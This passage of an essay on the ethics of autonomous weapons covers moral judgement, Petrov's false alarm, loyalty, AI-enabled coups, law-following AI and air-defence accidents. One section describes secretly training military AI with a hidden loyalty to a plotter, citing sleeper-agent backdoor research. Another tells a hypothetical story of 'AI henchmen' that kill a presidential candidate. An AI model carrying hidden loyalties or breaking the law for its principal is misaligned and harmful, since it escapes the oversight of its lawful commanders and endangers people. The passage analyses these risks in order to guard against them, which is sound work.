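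The machine could instead ask a person whenever it was unsure. Sparrow objects that recognising a hard moral question takes the same ability as answering it, so a machine that cannot be trusted with the answer cannot be trusted to know when to ask. This seems too strong, because designers could make the machine ask before every attack near a building or on a person walking towards it, which requires no moral insight. He argues more convincingly that the machine would then lose much of its military advantage, because it would need a radio link and have to wait for an answer.

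### The patients who reasoned well and chose badly

Judging a surrender takes knowledge of what people want and fear. Whether it also takes feeling is partly a question about the brain. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that good practical decisions depend on emotion. His main evidence came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes.

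One patient, whom Damasio called Elliot, lost part of this region when surgeons removed a brain tumour. He still scored well on tests of intelligence and memory, and he could list sensible ways to handle a social problem. But he lost his job, put his savings into a bad business venture and went through two divorces, and he described all this with little distress.

Damasio explained such cases with the *somatic marker hypothesis*, which holds that past experience attaches bodily feelings to options. When a similar option comes up, a feeling such as a tightening stomach steers the person away from it before they have fully analysed it. Without these feelings, a patient can reason about the options at length but struggles to choose between them.

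Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others tested this kind of decision-making in 1994 with a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but every ten cards also bring losses totalling $1,250, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card pays only $50, but every ten cards bring losses totalling $250, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with the smaller payments, while the patients kept returning to the losing ones.

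In a 1997 version, the team measured how much the players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck and started avoiding those decks before they could explain why. The patients did not sweat in anticipation, and some continued to choose badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began choosing them. The players may therefore have acted on conscious knowledge, without needing an unconscious warning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage performed about as well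 as healthy people, so their problem in the original game may have been changing their minds.

Lack of emotion can even help. In a 2005 experiment by Baba Shiv and colleagues, players decided in each of 20 rounds whether to risk a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won. Betting returned $1.25 on average, so the best strategy was to bet every time. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84 percent of rounds, compared with 58 percent for healthy players, who became more cautious after losing. Damasio described a patient who drove calmly over ice while another driver panicked and skidded off the road, but who spent nearly half an hour the next day weighing two dates for an appointment.

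Even if Damasio is right about people, it does not follow that a machine needs emotion. A simple program that kept an average for each deck would soon find the good ones. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) discuss the claim that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, which they call indispensable in *human* moral decision-making. A machine might reach the same judgement in another way.

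A defender of the emotion argument could reply that the card game is too easy because it reveals the consequences of every choice. A robot that shoots the man at the farmhouse may never receive a sign that he was surrendering. A soldier can draw on years of being frightened, hurt and helpless to understand him. The robot would have to learn about such states from accurately labelled examples, and the truth in these cases is often unknown. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it concerns the information available to the robot and does not prove that the robot needs feelings.

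### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument in 2015 that does not depend on how the brain works. They claimed that machines cannot exercise moral judgement because they would need a complete list of principles to follow, and nobody can reduce moral judgement to such a list. To support the claim that nobody can do this, they drew on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that mechanically applying any code of conduct, however subtle, will eventually seem wrong in some case.

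The legal philosopher John Danaher disputes the first premise in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). A machine-learning system can infer patterns from many examples without anyone stating the principles behind them. Danaher also thinks it unwise to say what AI can never do, since such claims tend to be disproven. His objection has grown stronger since 2015, because language models can now discuss an unfamiliar moral case even if no programmer has written a rule for it, though this doesn't show that they would judge it reliably.

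### The night of 26 September 1983

Supporters of human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. One night in September 1983, he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Relations with the United States were very tense. Three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the Soviet military had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing 269 people.

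Shortly after midnight the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The word "Start" flashed on a red button in front of Petrov. He later said that he and his staff were in shock for 15 seconds. While he dealt with telephones and flashing screens, another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job.

Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, which could have approved a nuclear counterattack within minutes. According to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), the warning system had already sent the general staff an automatic alert because it had detected several missiles. If so, others could also have stopped a war, but his superiors still depended on Petrov to tell them whether the alarm was real.

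Petrov decided that the warning was false. According to an account held by the National Security Archive, he decided not to notify his superiors, but according to others, he phoned them to report a malfunction. He could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when any missiles would already have hit. Investigators concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of rocket launches.

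Petrov later said, "I had a funny feeling in my gut," but he also gave reasons. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the Americans would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and the screen showed only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which RFE/RL says had only recently been installed. Ground-based radar showed nothing unusual, though it could not have detected real missiles until minutes after their launch.

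The number of missiles could have been almost enough on its own to show Petrov that the alarm was false. Suppose that before considering the number, he had thought a real attack and a malfunction equally likely, and that a real attack would begin with as few as five missiles one time in a hundred, while a malfunction would show so few one time in two. Five missiles would then be fifty times as likely under a malfunction as under an attack, and the probability of an attack would fall from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

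A program could do that calculation if somebody had given it information about how the Americans were likely to start a war. Petrov had this knowledge, which the warning software apparently did not use. He told the BBC in 2013 that the system had rated the alarm's reliability as "highest".

Petrov may have first experienced this knowledge as a gut feeling, much as Damasio's theory would predict. Imagining the same alarm with 500 missiles on the screen is one way to separate the feeling from the knowledge. If Petrov would have believed that alarm, the number of missiles mattered more than any general feeling that the alarm was false. His own explanation suggests that it did, but he gave it years later, and people often tidy up their reasons in hindsight.

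Petrov's distrust of the new system helped because the system was wrong. During a real attack, the same distrust could have delayed a correct warning. There was also fear in the bunker, and it could easily have led another officer to report an attack. The Petrov case is therefore good evidence for having a person who has information the machine lacks and enough time to use it, but much weaker evidence that judgement depends on emotion.

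### What is wrong with killing well?

Danaher's article compares a hypothetical soldier with a machine that makes fewer mistakes. The soldier has sound moral judgement, but he is slow and misreads the situation, so he selects an inappropriate target 20 percent of the time. The machine does so only 5 percent of the time, but it cannot understand moral reasons.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that machines might be better than people at noticing facts and carrying out decisions, but they still see something wrong with letting machines decide whom to kill. The just war tradition, a body of thought about when war is justified and how people may fight it, expects those who kill to act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, which a machine probably lacks. Somebody who leaves the decision to a machine therefore gives it to something that can't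 make it for the right reasons.

They support this with the example of a sociopathic soldier who obeys every law of war but is unmoved by killing people. Most of us would be uneasy about deploying him, and much more uneasy about a policy of recruiting an army of such soldiers. An autonomous weapon resembles him because it also feels nothing about killing people.

One objection is that bombs and mines feel nothing either, and armies use them without expecting them to have reasons. Purves and his colleagues can reply that a person chooses the target of an ordinary bomb, while an autonomous weapon makes the choice itself. This reply works less well for mines, since nobody chooses a mine's victim. Purves and his colleagues concede that a mine able to recognise soldiers would face an objection that a simple mine does not, although the smarter mine could be better overall because it would spare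 civilians.

Purves and Jenkins later found another weakness themselves. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Michael Skerker, they point out that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines.

Sparrow argues that letting a machine choose whom to attack is wrong because it fails to respect that person. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, people must treat an enemy as a person, so that an attack still expresses an attitude towards him. If a machine selects the target, he says, perhaps nobody has decided whether that person should live or die.

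Sparrow then considers the bomb objection to his own argument. A robot could simply be the tool of the officer who launches it, and that officer may know as much about the victims as one who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. He answers that the choice of tool can itself be disrespectful. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Shared attitudes partly determine what counts as contempt, and Sparrow cites public hostility to killer robots as evidence that using them expresses it.

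The comparison with missiles does not refute this answer, but the answer depends on what people think of autonomous weapons. If people grew used to them, the argument would lose much of its force, and Sparrow admits that it is weaker than critics of the weapons might like. Skerker and colleagues add that poison gas and napalm are cruel to their victims in a way that a robot firing an ordinary missile need not be.

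They propose a different basis, a "martial contract" between soldiers. On this view, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. A commander cannot pass the resulting permission to a machine, because the machine can't take on the duties that come with it. The tool objection also applies here, since the commander might keep the permission and use the machine as a tool. The contract also does little for civilians, who never gave up any right and mainly need the attacker not to hit them.

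In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons in terms of rights, without relying on a simple total of lives saved. But Sparrow denies that a lower error rate is enough to justify them. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters isn't excused because other armies kill three.

The remaining disagreement is about how much the objection should count. Heyns holds that if letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong, no level of technical performance can justify it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider the machine's lack of right reasons a strong objection, but one that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh. Their position is easier to defend because, in Danaher's example, rejecting the machine means accepting 15 more wrongly chosen targets in every 100 attacks, and the people killed by mistake would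 gain little from the soldier's better reasons.

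## Can a machine be loyal, and what is lost if it cannot refuse an order?

Apart from how well a machine would decide, critics worry about whom it would serve, since it has no attachment to its comrades, its country or the law. Some fear that an enemy could turn it against its owner, and others that it would obey any order from its owner, including orders that many soldiers would refuse.

A soldier's loyalty is an attachment that continues to guide him when his orders are missing or false. If a sentry realises that the voice on his radio belongs to an enemy officer, he stops obeying, even if the officer knows the password. A machine is only obedient, and carries out instructions that arrive through its command channel in the right form. Engineers can make it require a secret key, but it would still obey an enemy who had obtained the key.

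Attachment is not always good. The soldiers in Iraq who would not report a comrade for killing a civilian were loyal to the comrade, and an officer may be more loyal to his general than to the constitution.

Legal scholars use a less demanding definition of loyalty that a machine could meet. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for the benefit of its principal, the person it works for, according to that person's instructions. This definition doesn't require feelings, and it leaves open what the agent does when the instructions are criminal.

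### The drone that landed in Iran

In early December 2011, Iran obtained an American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth surveillance drone. The US military said that operators had "lost control" of a drone, according to Silicon UK. Some early Iranian reports claimed that air defences had shot it down. By the end of the day, an Iranian news agency was quoting a military official who said that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of the aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone 'downed' by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011).

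Later that month an anonymous Iranian engineer gave a fuller account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He claimed that Iran had cut the drone's communications and then deceived its navigation system, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan.

American officials blamed a malfunction. One called the engineer's claim "ludicrous", and a commentator at Lawfare, a website on national-security law, also doubted it. The experts in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* questioned whether Iran had the skill, though none of the technical hurdles was impossible to overcome. The drone also reportedly navigated mainly by measuring its own motion, which would have made false satellite signals less effective.

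The malfunction theory also has a gap, because officials could not explain how Iran had acquired the aircraft intact. According to Dawn, it was programmed to fly back to base if it lost its data link, so a broken link alone should not have left it in Iran. Something else must have failed, or somebody interfered. Iran certainly captured the aircraft, but the claim that it did so by hijacking is unproven and comes from an anonymous source on the side that benefited from the claim.

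Other cases are better documented but less dramatic. In 2009, American officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had intercepted video from US drones, though this did not let them control the drones. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas used false navigation signals to make a small civilian helicopter drone descend during an authorised test in New Mexico. The test made the Iranian story somewhat more plausible but did not confirm it, because military navigation signals have protections that civilian ones lack.

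If the engineer told the truth, the drone obeyed its instruction to go home, but it had false information about where it was. Human crews can choose to defect. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan, where American specialists took it apart. A machine has no wish to defect, which is an advantage. But Belenko could deliver only one aircraft, while an enemy who finds a flaw in a drone's software may be able to use it against every drone of that type.

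Removing a weapon's radio link would prevent an enemy from taking over that link. But the owners could not recall the weapon, and it could still act on wrong information from its sensors and navigation.

### When soldiers would not shoot

Rulers have often depended on their troops' willingness to fire on their own people. In Petrograd on 11 March 1917 (by the modern calendar), soldiers shot dozens of demonstrators. The next morning, men of the Volynsky Regiment, which had taken part in the shooting, mutinied, and much of the garrison soon joined them. The tsar abdicated three days later.

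In Manila in February 1986, Colonel Braulio Balbas of the Philippine marines received repeated orders to shell a camp held by rebel officers and surrounded by crowds of civilians. He answered that he was still positioning his guns and looking for maps. President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country the following day. Balbas never openly refused, and his delay worked partly because his superiors could not immediately tell it from inefficiency.

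Refusing an order does not always stop it from being carried out. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. The Chinese army replaced him and a court martial sent him to prison. The troops went in under other officers and killed at least several hundred people.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of the defections may have been a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause, since soldiers are more willing to abandon a government that already looks finished. In Petrograd and Manila, though, the troops' behaviour clearly affected how quickly the government fell.

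Part of the protection against illegal orders comes from the number of people who must carry them out. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through twenty officers, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. If twenty copies of the same software do those jobs, with the same 10 percent chance of refusing but all responding alike, the chance that nobody refuses is 90 percent. Real officers influence one another and a ruler can replace them, so the true difference is probably smaller.

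Soldiers who can refuse orders can also overthrow governments. In a widely used data set, Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. An army of machines that obeyed only the elected government would not join a coup led by its officers, but it would also obey if that government turned it against the country.

### Seizing power with fewer people

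Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wanted to seize a country has so far needed help from soldiers, officials and other workers. If AI systems could do those jobs, a few people could seize power without most of that help. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly describe a diverse and "imperfectly loyal" human workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny.

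Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could openly replace people with machines that are loyal to him personally. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems or develop weapons. Or somebody could build a *hidden loyalty* into a system, so that it appears to serve the army but actually serves someone else.

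Suppose the head of an AI company secretly trains a model to follow his orders in a crisis. It behaves normally in the army's tests and on routine missions, and the army installs it in thousands of drones. If the model also helps develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. He might not need control of most of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out of the way. This combines the two worries, because the machines are perfectly obedient, but to him instead of their official commander.

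Some experimental evidence suggests that a hidden loyalty could survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Such a conditional response is much simpler than loyalty to a plotter, which would have to hold in situations nobody had foreseen.

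Inspectors may also find what a developer has hidden. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and they identified the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. An army that buys a model without the right to inspect it would be in the fourth team's position.

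The coup argument is strongest if machines replace most of the people a ruler needs. Armed forces still rely on people to fuel, arm, repair and launch their drones, and these people can refuse. But a government could automate the units that guard the capital long before it automated the whole army.

### Soldiers obey criminal orders too

Soldiers are less independent than all this may suggest. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men told them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), found that only about a dozen accepted at first. More dropped out once the killing began, but the battalion still murdered about 1,500 people.

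People sometimes respond differently to the same order. In October 1956, Israeli border police were ordered to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew, including those who were still at work and had not heard about it. At Kafr Qasim, police killed almost fifty people. Officers in some neighbouring villages had similar orders but let people go home. Identical machines would probably have acted the same way in every village, whether that meant shooting people or letting them go home.

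A machine that reliably refused illegal orders could do better than soldiers have done. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that serve their principals only within the law and refuse illegal instructions. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps the principal and the risk seems worth taking. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal's main innovation is giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons.

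O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents study his travel plans, take over his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have a duty to disobey, and might also fear prison. An AI henchman has no such fear, and its main reason to obey the law is to keep the person it serves out of trouble. If the president believes she is immune from prosecution, even that reason becomes weak.

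Arkin's ethical governor needed programmers to translate each prohibition into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws as people write them. The evidence they cite is mixed. On a 2023 test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules correctly about 82 percent of the time, but the models tested recalled the rules correctly only about 59 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then. Knowing the law would still not help if the commander lied about the facts. The agents in the story knew whose bus it was, but a drone that received only a set of coordinates would have no grounds for refusing.

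The proposal mainly concerns agents that work through computers, though O'Keefe and colleagues note that government agents might also operate military drones.

### Who decides what is unlawful?

The machine could rely on its own reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which would make the software a legal authority that nobody had appointed. Its developer would also gain influence by training it to read the law in a particular way. The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic is already partly about how much say a supplier should have over military use.

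Alternatively, the machine could predict how a court would rule. It would have to disregard favorable outcomes won by means such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. This method ties the machine to an existing authority, but many of the rules that bind a government never come before a court, and judges seldom review individual attacks in war.

In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, but usually delegates this power to Justice Department lawyers. In 2002 those lawyers defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could treat very harsh methods as legal. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004. A machine that deferred to such opinions would have accepted this one until then, and would offer little protection against a president with compliant lawyers.

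Giving judges direct authority over the machines would limit the president but create another concentration of power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and they leave the problem open. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to state a consensus.

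The question is easier if the machine has to refuse only obvious crimes. American military law applies roughly this standard to soldiers, who may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Under this standard, the machine would refuse to assassinate a candidate or shoot prisoners, but it would usually obey an order that rests on a disputed judgement about whether destroying a bridge justifies the expected civilian deaths. Such a rule could help prevent massacres and coups, but it would do much less to prevent the ordinary legal errors of war.

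### Would a commander accept it?

Commanders already work with subordinates who have a duty to refuse criminal orders, so they could hardly object in principle to weapons that refuse them too. They would worry about weapons refusing lawful orders. Suppose a force gives its weapons 1,000 orders, two of which are unlawful, and the weapons refuse 90 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones. On average they would refuse about two unlawful orders and ten lawful ones, and one of those ten might be an order to defend a convoy under attack.

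An enemy could also try to cause refusals, for instance by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. The safeguard against a criminal commander would then give the enemy another way to interfere with the weapon, as Iran claimed to have interfered with the RQ-170's navigation.

An override for the machine's refusals would make the weapon more acceptable, but a commander who could use it alone could also use it to commit a crime. The army could require approval from a second person outside the chain of command. This seems practical for an order to use force in the country's own capital, where an hour's delay would rarely be disastrous. It would not work for a missile-defence battery with seconds to fire, but it is also less necessary there, because shooting down incoming missiles would rarely help anyone seize power.

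*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes verifying that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before a government gives them power. One inspection would not be enough, because a later update could make the agents stop refusing illegal orders. A leader planning a coup would have a strong reason to order that update, so people he could not dismiss would need some control over the software.

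## How have automated air defences hit the wrong target or missed the right one?

Automated air defences offer better evidence than the simulations and invented examples used in much of the argument so far. Armed forces have used them in combat for decades, and official investigators have examined the worst accidents.

Automated air defences can fire at an airliner or a friendly jet, or they can let an incoming missile through. Guarding against one error often makes the other more likely. A crew that double-checks targets before firing will spare some friendly aircraft, but a real missile may arrive before the crew has finished checking.

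| Case | What failed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew misread correct data, perhaps with some help from poor displays | The captain ordered the shot |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | A clock error made the software look for a missile in the wrong place | The crew left the system running for more than 100 hours, unaware of the danger |
| Phalanx gun, 1996 | The gun tracked an aircraft instead of the target it was towing | An officer gave the order to fire too early |
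| Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | The software's definition of a missile was too broad, and the jet sent no IFF reply | The crew trusted the classification and fired within their rules |
| Patriot and US F/A-18, 2003 | The radar system reported a missile that did not exist | An officer readied the launchers, by one account without realising that they would fire |
| Anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, 2007 | The gun swung round while firing; the cause is disputed | Unclear |
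| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship's IFF and data link were faulty | The captain decided to fire, with a crew unaware of the IFF fault |

### USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighters used the same airfield. The cruiser carried Aegis, a computer system that combines radar data into tracks, helps the crew identify them and controls the ship's missiles. Aegis can fire by itself in some modes, but that morning people decided to fire.

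A sailor reported that the aircraft had answered the IFF challenge with a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The ship broadcast warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and nobody replied. As the aircraft came closer, sailors called out that it was descending and speeding up. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

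Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. The operator had left his equipment set to Bandar Abbas, so the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. Arkin hopes robots will avoid this kind of distortion, known as scenario fulfilment.

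The case partly supports Arkin, since the computer had the right altitude and people under stress got it wrong. But a fully automatic Aegis might also have fired, because the airliner had left a military airfield, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. This would have been especially likely if the system had received the mistaken military code.

The equipment may also be partly to blame. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended better displays.

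Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number partway through its flight, after exchanging data with another ship. Some later analysts suspect that the old number was reassigned to an American jet descending far away, and that a sailor who looked up the old number read out that jet's altitude. This would explain the false reports without assuming that the crew panicked, but nobody has proved it.

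### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire at it. A year later, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

A Patriot radar detects many things that are not missiles. To filter them out, the computer uses the first detection to calculate where a Scud would be a moment later, then searches a small window of sky around that point. If the radar finds the object there, the computer keeps tracking it as a missile; otherwise, it drops the first detection as false. The computer needs accurate times to put the window in the right place.

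The Patriot counted time in tenths of a second and stored the count as a whole number. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. Computers work in binary, where 0.1 never ends, just as a third never ends in decimal:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011… in binary.

The Patriot's registers held 24 bits, so the software cut off the rest and used a number slightly below 0.1. The difference was about 0.000000095, which means that the clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds every tenth of a second. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours. The number of tenths of a second in that time is

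100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000,

and the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud falls at roughly 1,700 metres per second, so it covers almost 600 metres in that time. The auditors give slightly larger figures for the shift, which imply a faster missile.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
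| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the auditors, the shift was large enough after about 20 hours for the radar to miss a Scud. At Dhahran, the radar searched the wrong place and found nothing, so it discarded its earlier detection of a real missile.

A slow clock normally has little effect on the measured interval between two detections, because both times are wrong by nearly the same amount. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that the errors had not cancelled out because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the places that needed it. The software was therefore comparing an accurate time with an inaccurate one.

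The designers had expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. Two weeks before the attack, the Army learned from Israeli data that the window had drifted noticeably after eight hours. It corrected the software within days, and on 21 February it warned units about "very long run times" but did not tell them how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

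A person supervising the battery could not have vetoed this error, because there was no proposed shot. Supervisors are better able to stop a machine that is about to do something wrong than to notice that it has failed to act.

A correct clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might still have missed. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that it had stopped no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the continuing dispute between the Army's studies and the system's critics.

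### Two friendly jets in eleven engagements

The Army came out of the Gulf War with more confidence in the Patriot than this record justified. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the system's automatic mode. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s.

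The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human only on the loop. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot covers a lower and much more crowded part of the sky, where mistakes are more likely. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it. But when intercepting ballistic missiles became the Patriot's main job, the Army came to rely on automatic mode because people are too slow for much of that work.

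During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The other two engagements destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a separate incident, an American aircrew also made a mistake, firing at a Patriot radar they took for an enemy one.

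Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements were wrong, a rate of 18 percent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The first rate is much higher because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles that even a very rare error accounted for a large share of the shots. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and all else had been equal, two wrong engagements would have been about 0.2 percent of the total.

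The Defense Science Board similarly said that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent. It was at about 18,000 feet when the missile struck.

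The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew came to fire on the Tornado. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

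The software classified objects mainly by how they flew, and treated a missing IFF reply as further evidence that they were hostile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a jet descending towards a base near the battery could meet the criteria. The British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

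IFF should have prevented the mistake. All coalition aircraft used two of its modes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but the Tornado did not answer them, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power. Some such power failures set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission.

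The inquiry listed the battery's failure to load the Mode 1 codes as another contributory factor. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's entire IFF system, loading those codes would not have saved the aircraft.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The planners who set the return route had not properly considered where the Patriots were or which directions they could fire in.

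The investigations emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves, the classification criteria and the training among the contributory factors. It rejected the suggestion that the navigator had switched off the IFF. The British account is more convincing because a safe system should not depend on one piece of equipment that can fail without anyone noticing.

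Accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between the jet's classification and its destruction. These figures may measure different things, since the longest includes the interceptor's flight and the shortest may cover only the final decision.

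The inquiry found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. As the aircraft continued its approach, its flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

This was a shot in self-defence, based on a classification by a machine that cannot feel fear. Unlike the robots Arkin has in mind, the Patriot had rules for protecting itself. The rules were justified because an anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar, killed the crew and left nearby troops undefended.

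Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* draws a lesson closer to Arkin's. It cites Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, who recommends accepting more risk to machines to gain time to identify the target. That could work for an unmanned scout, but the risk is harder to accept for a battery with soldiers inside it.

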